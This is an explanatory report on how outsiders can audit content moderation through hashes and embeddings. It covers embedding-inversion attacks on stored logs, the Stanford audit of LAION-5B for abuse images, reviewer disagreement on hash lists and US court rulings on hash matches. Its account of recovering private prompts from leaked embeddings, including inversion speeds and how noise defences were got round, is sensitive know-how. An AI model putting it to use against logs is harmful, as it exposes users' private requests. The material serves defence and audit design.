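Xiao's 81.3% is for the best of three embedding models and means that about six tokens in 32 are wrong. In the tests for which Xiao reports exact matches, only 13% to 14% of texts were recovered exactly. The printed examples are worse than the 81.3% suggests. A sentence about how artificial intelligence had changed modern society was reconstructed as text that began "The revolution of artificial society is a new technology". That sentence was shorter than the texts in the main test, which may have made the reconstruction worse.

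The speed of inversion also matters if someone steals a whole log. Zhang and colleagues needed about 30 seconds on one graphics card to invert an email, so a million entries would take almost a year. Xiao's method takes 0.15 seconds per text and could process a million in under two days.

All the methods that Raelijohn and colleagues reviewed require either access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. An auditor would normally have both. The auditor needs the model to embed a complainant's prompt, and every test request they find in the log gives them another pair. Hiding the model's name from outsiders would help only a little, because Raelijohn and colleagues could tell which of several known models a search system was using just from the documents it returned.

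### A rough copy can still expose someone

Exact recovery matters most when the wording itself is dangerous. If a log held embeddings of a generator's answers, including some that gave working instructions for a weapon, a recovered copy with the wrong quantities would be much less useful to an attacker than an exact one. Partial recovery is still a privacy risk, because a name and a subject may be enough to harm someone.

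Zhang and colleagues tested this on emails from Enron. From one embedding they recovered a clumsy sentence congratulating somebody on a promotion to "MD", which was what the email was about. For one embedding model, the recovered emails scored 22 out of 100 for word overlap with the originals, but GPT-4 classified 92% of them as leaking some information about the original. Across four embedding models, this share ranged from 82% to 92%.

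Chen and colleagues tested whether named things, such as organisations, places and dates, reappeared in the recovered text. This is stricter than testing for "any information", since a reconstruction that revealed only the general topic could pass that test. The scores were between 20 and 24 out of 100 overall, and about 28 to 34 for organisations.

Inversion can also get names wrong. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, it recovered an advertisement for flights from Hermosillo, Mexico, almost perfectly but changed the city to Las Vegas. The sentence reads just as smoothly with the wrong city. If a leaked log contained the embedding of a request to undress a named colleague, inversion might recover the request but name the wrong person.

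*Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) similarly distinguishes recovering single words from recovering whole sentences, and focuses its defence on the sensitive words. That would suit an audit log, since an auditor comparing requests needs to know their subject but can usually do without the names in them.

### Does adding noise help?

The simplest defence is to add a little random noise to each vector before storing it. Morris and colleagues found that a small amount stopped their own method and barely affected search. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) explains why the method fails. The method compares the stored vector with the embedding of the current guess. If the system adds noise to both, the difference between them contains noise from both, and when the guess is nearly right, most of that difference is noise. For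 a vector of 768 numbers and the usual amount of noise, the noise added to one vector has a length of about 0.28, and the difference between two such noise vectors has a length of about 0.39, or √2 times as much.

This protection soon failed against Zhang and colleagues' method, which looks for readable text whose embedding is close to the target. Small amounts of noise hardly affected the method. On one embedding model, word overlap with the original text was 62 with very light noise and 60 with ten times as much. Another tenfold increase reduced the overlap to 30 but also made the embeddings useless for search.

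Wang and colleagues then repaired the original method by training a network, using only noisy vectors, to remove the noise first. The repair improved the standard score for matching phrases by about 154%. This gain is relative, and a rise from 4 to 10 would be a 150% gain. Even so, noise protects the text less well than the 2023 experiment suggested.

More noise degrades the embeddings too much for the auditor. When Chen and colleagues added enough to cut their ROUGE-L score on an OpenAI model from 38 to 21, accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 74.5% to 49.5%, compared with about 33% for guessing. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) likewise says that a system can add only minimal noise if it must still find the right texts.

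The evidence on differential privacy, a mathematical standard that limits how much a published value can depend on the exact input, is harder to interpret. By Chen and colleagues' own figures, this defence worked rather well, although they say that none of the defences they tried was effective. They point out that their attack kept more than 25% of its score under differential privacy, but random vectors scored 29% of the undefended result in the same test, so the attack had been reduced to guessing. A classifier trained on the protected vectors could still tell good film reviews from bad ones 94.5% of the time.

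Kim and colleagues report that their newer method still recovers text protected by differential privacy, with a ROUGE-L score of between 13 and 25, compared with 26 without protection. However, they set the amount of noise on a different scale from Chen and colleagues. If both teams use the same definition, Kim and colleagues' strongest protection was about 32 times weaker than Chen and colleagues' weakest, so the newer result does not overturn the older one. The film-review test does not show that an auditor could still find the 50 requests most like a nurse's question, because that is much harder than telling good reviews from bad.

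Seputis and colleagues prefer a simpler defence, storing each number less precisely. In their tests, rounding to 8 bits made inversion less successful and left search largely intact. They tested it only against the 2023 method, which adding noise had also stopped.

### Learning what to leave out

Noise damages useful and sensitive information alike. *Eguard* (Liu, Yao and colleagues) instead trains a second network to rewrite each embedding before it is stored. During training, the network is penalised for any statistical link between its output and the original text, and for mistakes on the tasks the embeddings are meant to support. Ideally, the new vector keeps only what those tasks need.

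On sentiment analysis with one embedding model, the new network cut an attacker's score for recovering tokens from 94% to 5%, while accuracy on the task fell only from 94.3% to 93.8%. Two defences based on differential privacy cut the attacker's score to 9% and 7%, but accuracy fell to 61% and 55%. The new network also reduced token recovery to about 5% or less on three OpenAI models.

The tests come from the team that designed the defence, and noise also looked effective until somebody built an attack to handle it. Protection and accuracy both dropped when the researchers trained the network on one embedding model and used it on another. An audit would need a network trained to compare requests. If the provider trained that network, the provider could influence which requests look alike, and could make refused questions seem less similar to answered ones than they were.

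No defence can remove the subject of a request and still let the auditor search by subject. If the auditor can find all the questions about overdoses, so can a thief with the same tools. A good defence might hide the wording and the names, but the provider would still have to restrict access to the log.

### Longer texts

Most of these experiments used texts of a sentence or two, while users often paste whole pages into a prompt. A vector has the same number of entries whether the text has ten words or a thousand, so the wording of a long text should be harder to recover. Seputis and colleagues found that the 2023 method is sensitive to text length, which can easily make it perform worse.

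Zhang and colleagues' results are less clear. For passages of 16, 32, 64 and 128 tokens, the word overlap was 52, 50, 48 and 53, respectively. They describe inversion as generally harder for longer texts, but the longest passages had the highest overlap. Long passages share more words such as "the" and "of" by chance, which may have raised the last figure. The cosine similarity between the recovered and original texts fell steadily as passages got longer, from 0.81 to 0.73.

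*Rep2Text* (2025) tries to recover a text from a single vector inside a language model, which is similar to, but not the same as, an embedding made for search. The score for matching words fell from 0.46 at 16 tokens to 0.30 at 128, and was still 0.30 at 256. The score for recovering the topic was still 0.68 at 256 tokens. An embedding of a page-long prompt may therefore hide the exact wording but still easily reveal the subject.

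A provider could easily lose this advantage by splitting long documents into short passages and embedding each one, because an attacker could then invert the passages one at a time. Search systems often split documents this way to make the relevant part easier to find, and an auditor might well ask the provider to do the same.

### What a secret embedding still fails to prove

Even if the provider keeps the log safe, an embedding is poor evidence of what a user wrote, because quite different wordings can have nearly the same vector. For one embedding model, Zhang and colleagues produced texts whose vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with those of the originals, but whose word overlap with the originals scored only 38 out of 100.

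A higher cosine similarity does not guarantee a better match in wording. On GTR, the researchers' first attempts had an average cosine of 0.94 and a word overlap of 32. After a correction step, the cosine fell to 0.87 but the overlap rose to 54.

An embedding therefore cannot replace a cryptographic hash. If an auditor asks to see the prompt behind an entry, a provider could hand over a milder version with a very similar vector, and the auditor might attribute the small difference to rounding. Storing a commitment to the original prompt beside the embedding would expose the swap, as a cryptographic hash does for a swapped image.

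There is also no single cosine value that means "the same request" for every embedding model. After correction, Zhang and colleagues' texts had similar word overlap on two models, 53 and 50, but the average cosine was 0.94 on one and 0.81 on the other. An auditor who counted everything above 0.9 as similar would treat the two sets very differently.

Vectors from different models cannot be compared directly. This is obvious when the vectors differ in size, as with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which produces 1,536 numbers, and its text-embedding-3-large, which produces 3,072. It is easier to miss when the sizes match, as they do for text-embedding-ada-002 and text-embedding-3-small, because the cosine formula then gives a result, though a meaningless one. In the toy example, a new version of the model might place "paracetamol overdose" at (1, −2, 2), where the old version put "mortgage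 rates". The cosine between the old and new vectors for the same phrase would be 0, and an auditor might conclude that the two requests had nothing in common.

Two models can also differ in which texts they place close together. Raelijohn and colleagues could identify a search system's model because different models return different documents for the same question. An auditor who looked at the ten requests nearest to the nurse's question might therefore get a different ten after an upgrade, and form a different impression of whether the provider had treated her fairly.

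Chen and colleagues' method of translating between models is a partial fix. With 1,000 pairs, the translated vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with their targets. But when Kim and colleagues fitted the translation to general web text and tested it on medical papers, the similarity was only about 0.3. The reliable solution is to re-embed every old prompt with the new model, which the provider cannot do if it has deleted the prompts.

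## What have outside researchers found by auditing AI training data this way?

Hashes and embeddings are much more useful to an auditor who can trace them back to the material, or ask someone else to. Researchers have done this with training data, the images and text from which AI models learn. For *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), Thiel, of the research group Stanford Internet Observatory, searched the dataset LAION-5B, parts of which were used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, and found many hundreds of known abuse images. The researchers viewed none of the abuse content, according to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

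### A dataset made of links

LAION, a German nonprofit, compiled LAION-5B from a crawl of the public web. The dataset has about 5.85 billion entries, each with a link to an image, a caption, and some computed values, including a classifier's estimate of how likely the image is to be unsuitable for work. It doesn't include the images themselves, so anyone who wants to train a model on them has to download them from the links.

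LAION had tried to filter out abuse images before releasing the dataset, so an audit of the published entries would also test that filter. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) reports that the audit followed a tip from Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who had found a suspicious caption. In an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), Thiel said that the first sample the team checked produced no matches, which made them think about how to search such a large dataset properly.

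The Stanford researchers used PhotoDNA as an online service. They submitted a link, and Microsoft's system fetched the image and compared its hash with those of known abuse images, so nobody at Stanford had to download it. By default the service accepted about five links a second, so checking every entry would have taken 37 years.

### How 27 matches led to 88 more

The team therefore started with the entries that LAION's classifier had rated most likely to be explicit. This saved a lot of time, but the first search left out any abuse image that the classifier had rated as harmless.

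When PhotoDNA found a match, the team sent the link to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity whose analysts may lawfully open such images. The analysts could confirm the match, reject it, or say that the person's age was unclear. A false match would have done more harm than in an ordinary count, because the team used confirmed images to look for others. Thiel gave the example of a falsely matched photo of a toaster, which would have misdirected the next search.

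That next step was a nearest-neighbour search, which compares one image's embedding with those of the others and returns the *k* closest images, where the searcher chooses *k*. If each embedding had only two numbers, a hamburger photo might be at (3, 4), another burger at (4, 3), an ice cream at (0, 5) and a bicycle at (4, −3). The last three have cosine similarities to the first of 0.96, 0.8 and 0, so a search with *k* = 2 returns the second burger and the ice cream.

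The search always returns *k* images, even if none is very similar, so the neighbours still need to be checked. The Stanford team ran them through PhotoDNA. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives the counts for the first part of the dataset that the team searched.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| First PhotoDNA matches | 27 |
| Neighbours of those matches | 2,773 |
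| Neighbours whose links still worked | 1,954 |
| Further PhotoDNA matches | 88 |
| Different images among those 88 | 43 |

MediaPost isn't a perfect source, since it describes the Canadian Centre as an AI platform. But its counts fit Thiel's statement to Hendrix that about 30% of the links the team checked were dead. In the table, 819 of the 2,773 neighbours, or 29.5%, had dead links.

The search was efficient. About one in 22 of the neighbours with working links matched a known abuse image, whereas the audit eventually identified about one suspected image per 1.8 million entries across the whole dataset.

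These early matches are only a small part of the final total. The team later checked hundreds of thousands of neighbours and added two other methods. They ran a classifier from Thorn, a child safety nonprofit, on images that PhotoDNA did not recognise, and sent the highest-scoring ones to the Canadian Centre. This was the only part of the audit designed to find abuse images that were not yet on any list. NCMEC also gave the team access to a list of cryptographic hashes, which they compared with hashes already in the dataset's metadata.

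The audit found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, of which outside bodies validated 1,008. 404 Media reports both figures, but also says that third parties confirmed at least 2,000 entries, which contradicts the count of 1,008. The lower count is the safer figure for confirmed images. The other 2,218 suspected instances may include some false matches.

### Why Thiel called the total an undercount

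Thiel's report calls the result "inherently a significant undercount" and gives four reasons. Hash lists are incomplete, so PhotoDNA could not recognise every abuse image. Many links had stopped working since LAION collected them. The team had no access to LAION's original reference images, which would have let them check the dead links. The classifier that chose the first candidates was not very accurate.

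The effect of dead links is the easiest to estimate. If 30% of the links to abuse images were dead, the original number of images would be about 43% higher than the number still reachable. Thiel suggested that 30% to 50% of links were dead, and expected abuse images to disappear faster than others. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true total could be two to five times what the team had found.

Whether dead links should count depends on what the auditor wants to know. They no longer matter to someone who downloads the images today, but they do matter for Stable Diffusion, whose developers downloaded their training images earlier, when more of the links worked.

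### Removing the links without opening them

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. It could not simply delete the bad entries and upload the rest because, as Thiel told Hendrix, people could have used the public record of changes to see which links had been removed and find the images.

In August 2024 LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B with 2,236 suspected links removed. It also removed tens of millions of other entries to hide which links were suspected. LAION had computed a cryptographic hash of every image in early 2023 to stop attackers from swapping the images behind the links. These hashes meant it could compare the dataset with lists of known abuse images without opening any links, even if the links were dead.

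| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The matches add up to 2,861, but LAION gives the sum as 2,236, probably because some images were on more than one list and 625 of the matches were repeats.

The table also shows how much an audit depends on its hash list. An auditor with only the British list would have found fewer than 1% of the links that LAION removed. The two charities' lists together account for at most 1,147 links, so at least 1,089, nearly half, matched only the hashes that Thiel supplied. Some of those links may have led to suspected rather than confirmed abuse images, but LAION would have had no reason to remove them without the Stanford audit.

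LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the links leading to abuse images known to the two charities, and says this refutes claims of many thousands. The bound is plausible for exact copies, since many of the links are probably dead. However, exact matching misses altered copies, and no list includes images that nobody has reported. The bound covers neither, so Thiel's higher guess could still be right.

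Perceptual hashes miss some altered copies, as Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's tests on portraits showed, so LAION's filter would probably have let through a few known abuse images even if LAION had consulted a child safety organisation from the start. Thiel was also too optimistic when he told Hendrix that LAION could have filtered out 100% of them with such advice.

LAION complained that it first heard of the findings from a journalist, one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is reasonable, because the links stayed public in the meantime and security researchers normally warn the organisation responsible before they tell the press.

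Cleaning the dataset did not change the models that developers had already trained on it. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel praised LAION's improvements but called for the "tainted models" to be withdrawn. That same week, Runway ML took down an older version of Stable Diffusion that Stanford had singled out.

### NudeNet

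The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, published in October 2025, describes an audit of NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train classifiers to detect nudity. The centre found nearly 680 images that are known or suspected to show child sexual abuse or other harmful treatment of minors. More than 120 of the images show victims whom the authorities or the centre had already identified.

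This audit was simpler than Stanford's because the centre could do everything itself. It matched the images against abuse images it already knew, and its analysts looked at the results. They did not search for abuse images new to the centre, so this total is probably too low as well.

About one in 1,000 NudeNet images was abusive or suspected to be, a far higher rate than in LAION-5B. The two rates are not directly comparable, because NudeNet consists largely of sexual images and the centre counted a wider range of harmful material. The finding affects moderation because companies and researchers use nudity classifiers to decide what to flag. The centre found more than 250 academic works that cited or used the dataset or a classifier trained on it. It examined 50 of them more closely and found that 13 had used the images and 29 had relied on the classifier.

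NudeNet had been available since June 2019 through Academic Torrents, a website for sharing research data. The site removed the identified images after a notice from the centre. Anyone could have downloaded the collection during those six years, but a researcher without the centre's legal position would have risked prosecution by checking it.

### A million reports from Amazon

Most companies do not publish their training data. Thiel told Hendrix that the LAION audit was possible only because the dataset was open, and suspected that closed models had similar problems. When a company audits its own data, outsiders have to rely on what it reports.

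Amazon scanned its training data throughout 2025 and sent NCMEC more than a million reports of suspected CSAM. A Bloomberg investigation carried by The Star, *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), quotes an NCMEC official as saying that the police could do nothing with the reports. Amazon had not said where the images came from. A Stanford researcher's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (Pfefferkorn) adds that, according to NCMEC, the reports contained neither the images nor their hashes.

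Because the reports gave so little detail, people misunderstood them for months. Amazon had filed 380,000 of them in the first half of 2025 and ticked the "Generative AI" box on NCMEC's form. Journalists and politicians took this to mean that AI had made the images. In January 2026 Amazon told Bloomberg that none of the images were AI-generated and that its scan had matched them to a list of known abuse images. Pfefferkorn's letter initially described all 380,000 as known CSAM, but an update later noted that Amazon had admitted its loose matching threshold produced many false positives.

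Amazon later had people review the images and found that only 4,376 of the 1,098,047 it had reported from its training data were CSAM. The other 99.60% were false positives, and Amazon withdrew those reports.

Amazon says that it scanned billions of items. If that means at least two billion, its false-positive rate was at most about one in 1,800. That is close to the rate that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's results implied for celebrity portraits and a list of ten million hashes. The similarity may be a coincidence, since Amazon has not said which hash function it used or how long its list was. Still, Amazon's result suggests that a system scanning ordinary web images can make errors at about that rate if its operator sets a loose enough threshold.

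If the reports had included perceptual hashes and the list entries they matched, NCMEC could have seen much earlier how many matches were weak. Pfefferkorn notes that NCMEC's reporting system had no specific field for a perceptual hash.

It is also unclear how much other companies found. The NCMEC official told Bloomberg that those companies had together made "a handful of reports" about training data, but NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* puts the number for 2025 at more than 12,000. That is far fewer than Amazon's million, but three times the number of images Amazon eventually confirmed. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that their scans had led to reports. Anthropic said it also scans its training data but had not reported any such material from it.

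### What would an audit of moderation decisions lack?

Stanford's audit relied on an open dataset, trusted hash lists and an organization that was allowed to look at the images. An auditor of a private company's moderation decisions could probably get help with the last two. The Canadian Centre and NCMEC already have hash lists and analysts who look at abuse images. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its analysts review each image or video at least three times before adding its hash. American law restricts whom NCMEC may give hashes to, but Stanford got access to one of its lists.

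An auditor of a company's decisions about uploads has no open dataset to work from, because the company cannot publish its users' private photos and may delete the ones it removes. A complete log of cryptographic hashes would be a partial substitute. An auditor could compare it with a hash list, as LAION did, and find exact copies of known abuse images that the company had let through. The Canadian Centre could check less certain matches by opening links that still worked, but an auditor could not do this for deleted uploads.

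Testing the model instead of the data would avoid some of these problems. WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, a July 2026 press release, describes a way to test, without generating any illegal material, whether a generative model can produce it. An auditor could use such a test to learn what a model can generate, but not how the company handled a particular upload or request.

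Because LAION-5B was open, Thiel could count abuse images that LAION's filter had missed, though not harmless ones that it had wrongly removed. Amazon's figures, by contrast, cover the images that its scan flagged, including more than a million false positives, but not any abuse images among the billions of items that passed.

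## Can a hash or an embedding show that a decision was right?

When a matcher flags an upload, it repeats a judgement that a person made earlier about another copy of the image. If a reviewer listed an innocent beach photo by mistake, every platform that uses the list will remove copies of that photo, and each log entry will show a perfect match. An auditor who found a thousand such entries would still have only one person's word that the photo was illegal. How strong a match is as evidence therefore depends on how carefully people reviewed the listed image.

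### How an image gets onto a hash list

Most suspected abuse images reach reviewers through hotlines, nonprofits that take reports from the public. A smaller share comes from police investigations. Many people in the field regard agreement between three trained reviewers as the standard for listing an image, but practice varies a lot. For *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?*, Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou (2026) interviewed 14 experts at seven organisations, including law enforcement agencies and hotlines. Five of the organisations run hash databases, which the researchers describe without identifying the owners.

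| Organisation | Reviews before listing | What reviewers see of earlier votes | What it lists | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Three | Only how many there are | Child and animal pornography | 2 to 10 million |
| B | No set number, as members add hashes themselves | Not known | Material that meets shared criteria | 2 to 10 million |
| C | Three | How many there are, perhaps more | Severe abuse of real children under 13 | Under 500,000 |
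| D | One, two, three or more, depending on the case | Depends on the workflow | Abuse images with up to 21 descriptive tags | 2 to 10 million |
| E | Two, formerly three | The votes themselves | CSAM and material "harmful to children" | Over 10 million |

A match with organisation C's list is strong evidence that an upload is illegal almost anywhere. Organisation E has the largest database, but its second category presumably includes some lawful pictures. An auditor who knows only that an upload matched E's list can't tell which category the match was in.

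Organisation E dropped the third review after an internal evaluation found that it added little. One interviewee called triple review a "massive waste of time and reviewers", but others thought it was worthwhile. The 14 interviewees were evenly split on whether to use two or three reviews in future.

Requiring three votes is also a weaker safeguard if reviewers can keep voting. At organisation A, an image on which reviewers disagree stays in the queue, may get more reviews, and enters the database once three people have voted to list it. Suppose half of all reviewers would consider an image illegal. There is a one in eight chance that its first three reviewers all vote to list it, but a one in two chance that at least three of its first five do. Rottier and colleagues do not say whether votes against an image can keep it out, so an auditor should ask to see every vote.

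Google adds a hash to its own list only after an employee has looked at the image and confirmed that it is apparent child pornography, according to a company declaration quoted in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Miller* (2020). The image also gets one of four labels, which combine two age groups with two types of content, as the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Wilson* (2021) explains. Google apparently keeps the hash and the label but not the image, so nobody can later check the original to see whether the employee was right.

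### How often do trained reviewers disagree?

Rottier and colleagues also tested how consistently experts judge the same files. Two reviewers from the Dutch National Police, who do this work every day, sorted 2,031 images and videos into CSAM, animal pornography and other. A colleague had already classified every file. The two reviewers could see earlier votes for all but 1,000 of the files.

| | Votes hidden | Votes visible |
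|---|---|---|
| Files on which the two agreed | 89.4% | 97.1% |
| Kappa, all files | 0.670 | 0.893 |
| Kappa, images | 0.601 | 0.893 |
| Kappa, videos | 0.812 | 0.829 |

Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance. If *p*ₒ is the share of files on which two reviewers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The figures for hidden votes imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 68% of the files, probably because most of them fell into one category. The 89.4% is therefore less impressive than it looks.

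In the police experiment, reviewers agreed more when they could see earlier votes, but they may simply have followed those votes. One reviewer admitted looking at others' answers in some doubtful cases. The two phases also used different files, which may explain part of the difference in agreement. *Beyond Accuracy* (Rottier, 2025), a master's thesis on the same experiment, cites studies of medical imaging and academic peer review in which, by contrast, blind reviewing improved agreement.

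Kappa was higher for videos than for images when the votes were hidden, but higher for images when the votes were visible. The researchers' conclusion that agreement was consistently higher for videos is therefore true only of the files with hidden votes.

With votes visible, all three reviewers gave the same answer on 91.6% of the files. They disagreed on the other 8.4%. Rottier and colleagues at one point discuss this as if it were a false-positive rate, but it also includes cases where one reviewer wanted to list an image and two did not. According to the table, the two later reviewers agreed with each other on 97.1% of the files, so on about 5.5% they must both have disagreed with the original reviewer. This figure is more useful because it gives some idea of the risk of relying on one person, although the original reviewer may have been too strict in some cases and too lenient in others.

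These percentages do not carry over directly to a real hash list. A police expert picked the files to cover a range of ages and severity. The police system also recorded near-identical copies as separate files, so one decision could count several times.

The researchers went through 49 disputed files with both reviewers to find out why they had disagreed. The most common reason was that only one reviewer had recognised a picture as part of a known series. Under Dutch case law, a picture that looks innocent can count as CSAM if it belongs to a series that includes explicit abuse. The reviewers also disagreed about ages, about whether a pose was sexual, and about captions that gave a neutral picture a sexual meaning. A hash of the picture contains none of this information. Even an auditor allowed to open a listed image from such a series might wrongly conclude that it did not belong on the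 list.

Time pressure causes mistakes too. One reviewer reported going through 120,000 images in a day, which would be about four a second over eight hours.

### What have American courts made of a match?

American appeals courts have had to decide whether a hash match can substitute for looking at a file. The question arises when a company reports a match without opening the file, and a police officer then opens it without a warrant. The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable government searches, but under the private search doctrine, the police may repeat a search that a private party has already made, as long as they go no further. In a 1984 case about a damaged parcel, the Supreme Court allowed such a search because there was a "virtual certainty" that the officer would find nothing else of significance.

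The Fifth Circuit held in *United States v. Reddick* (2018) that an officer who opens a matched file only repeats the company's search. The Sixth Circuit agreed in *Miller*, as did the Eleventh Circuit in *United States v. Brillhart* (2026). The Ninth Circuit held in *Wilson* that opening the file goes further than the company's search and needs a warrant. The Second Circuit took the Ninth Circuit's view in *United States v. Maher* (2024), as did the Fourth Circuit in *United States v. Lowers* (2026).

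| Court | Did the officer need a warrant? | Evidence that the hash was accurate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | No | A statement in an earlier ruling | Conviction upheld |
| Sixth Circuit | No | A finding that the defendant did not dispute | Conviction upheld |
| Ninth Circuit | Yes | A vague company declaration | Conviction vacated |
| Second Circuit | Yes | Apparently none | Conviction upheld because the police acted in good faith |
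| Fourth Circuit | Yes | None | Conviction upheld because the link to the later evidence was too weak |
| Eleventh Circuit | No | Undisputed testimony | Conviction upheld, new sentence ordered |

The constitutional dispute is mainly about privacy. Courts that require a warrant argue that a Google employee who once looked at a stranger's copy of an image did not look inside the defendant's file, which would be true even if hashes never made mistakes. The Second Circuit said that a match may well give the police enough grounds for a warrant. In Wilson's case, a California appeals court had upheld the search of the same four email attachments a year before the Ninth Circuit found it unlawful.

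An auditor needs to know whether a match is accurate, but the court opinions contain little information about this. The Fifth Circuit, quoting one of its own unpublished rulings, wrote that comparing hashes identifies abuse images "with almost absolute certainty". It described a hash that changes whenever the file does, but Microsoft had used PhotoDNA, which also matches altered copies.

The Sixth Circuit cited a manual that put the chance of two different files sharing a hash at 1 in 9,223,372,036,854,775,808, or 1 in 2⁶³. That figure is wrong for MD5, a common 128-bit hash, for which the chance would ideally be 1 in 2¹²⁸, and it doesn't apply to perceptual hashes. In *Lowers*, the government's lawyer gave the judges the same number, rounded to 1 in 9.2 quintillion. When asked which expert in the record had supplied it, the lawyer conceded that none had.

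The Eleventh Circuit had better evidence, because an investigator testified that two files with the same hash are the same file. The court also listed other rulings in support, including one that accepted an error rate of one in 50 billion, the figure that began as a target for PhotoDNA. But in *Maher* and *Lowers*, Google's staff said its hashes find "exact or very similar" images. Google may use more than one kind of hash, so an auditor would need to know which kind produced each match.

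The Fourth Circuit pointed out that even a perfect algorithm repeats a reviewer's mistake. It cited a 2024 case in which Facebook reported a match for material that did not meet the federal definition of CSAM. It also noted that companies must report "apparent" CSAM, which it understood to include debatable images. A company can therefore apply its reporting rule correctly and still report a lawful image.

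*Lowers* also contains a little evidence in favour of matching. Google had matched 156 files from one account, and a reviewer opened 31 of them and judged all 31 to be apparent CSAM. If those 31 were a random sample, probably fewer than about 9% of the 156 matches were wrong. The result covers only one user's files, but it is based on a person viewing files, unlike the odds that the lawyers and courts quoted.

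### When is a match good evidence?

The Eleventh Circuit makes the best argument for relying on a match. A person has already viewed and judged the image, so the computer only has to recognise it, and computers are better than people at telling whether two files are identical.

That argument works well for an audit if the original review was good. If an upload has the same SHA-256 hash as an image that three trained people all judged illegal without seeing one another's votes, the auditor has good reason to accept the removal without asking anyone to look again. Avoiding another viewing is also better for the victim and the reviewers.

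A new review could even be weaker evidence than the old ones. The two Dutch experts disagreed on about one file in ten when they could not see earlier votes, so if one new reviewer contradicts three earlier ones, the new reviewer may well be wrong. If each reviewer wrongly called 5% of innocent images illegal, and their mistakes were independent, all three would make that mistake on only one innocent image in 8,000. Real reviewers have similar training and hesitate over the same kinds of picture, so they will make the same mistake more often than that, especially if they can see one another's votes.

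The argument is much weaker for an image that one employee reviewed years ago and the company then deleted. It is also weaker for a perceptual match, because the auditor has to allow for false matches as well as reviewers' mistakes.

### Images that are on no list

Classifiers mostly judge images that nobody has reviewed, so they have no earlier judgement to rely on. AI is increasing the number of such images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reports in *Harm without limits* (2026) that in 2025 its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse. It identified 3,443 AI-generated videos that year, up from 13 in 2024. AI-generated material is still a small share of what the charity deals with, and these counts cover only what reached its analysts.

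Once an analyst has added an AI-generated image to a hash list, a matcher can find copies of it, as it can for any other listed image. But people who make such images can easily produce new ones, and no list can contain a new image until someone has found and reviewed it. On one dark web forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 custom AI models for generating this kind of material.

Even experts can struggle to tell whether an image is real. The Internet Watch Foundation says its analysts can sometimes recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the victim and know the event never happened. Whether a decision was right can depend on this, because some rules treat real and synthetic images differently. British law bans AI-generated abuse images however realistic they are, while American law depends partly on whether the image shows a real child. Organisation C in the Dutch study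 would leave a wholly synthetic image off its list, even if possessing it were a crime. A hash does not record whether a camera or a model made the picture. An embedding might hold some trace of that, but not what an analyst knows about the victim.

Disagreement between reviewers also limits how precisely an auditor can check a classifier against their labels. On the Dutch files with hidden votes, a classifier that agreed with one expert 89% of the time would have done about as well as the other expert.

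### The same words with two right answers

For text, a decision can depend on facts that are not in the request. Suppose a tutoring company lets its model help with practice papers but forbids it to answer questions from an exam in progress. A student practising at home types "What is the answer to question 4?" and the model helps. Another student types the same words during an exam, and the model refuses. Both decisions are correct, but the two requests would have identical cryptographic hashes and embeddings in the log.

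The provider could hash the whole conversation instead, including its own instructions to the model. The two hashes would then differ, but would not show what had changed. Embeddings of the two conversations would probably show that both were about exams, but might not show which exam was in progress, because "the exam has finished" and "the exam has not finished" have nearly the same words and the same subject. If only the company's timetable shows when the exam began, the auditor needs the timetable.

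Comparing embeddings can show an auditor that a model treated similar requests differently, but not which decisions were right. The comparison would also miss a mistake the model made every time, such as refusing all nurses' questions about overdoses.

An auditor could also ask experts to label a set of harmless test requests as acceptable or not, and compare the logged embeddings with the embeddings of those requests. If the ten test requests closest to a refused one were all labelled acceptable, the refusal would look doubtful. Like a hash match, this method relies on an earlier human judgement, but the experts judged a different request from the one in the log.

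## Can an outsider check hash matching without seeing the images or the list?

A match is only as reliable as the hash list behind it, and services keep their lists secret so that offenders cannot test which images a matcher would catch. In an end-to-end encrypted service, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so the company cannot see the photos. Private hash matching can still compare the photos with the list, but it leaves an auditor with even less to examine than usual. Several research groups have therefore proposed proofs that outsiders could check instead.

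### How two parties can compare secret lists

Private hash matching builds on private set intersection. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) describes this as a protocol that lets two parties find the items their sets share without learning anything else about each other's sets.

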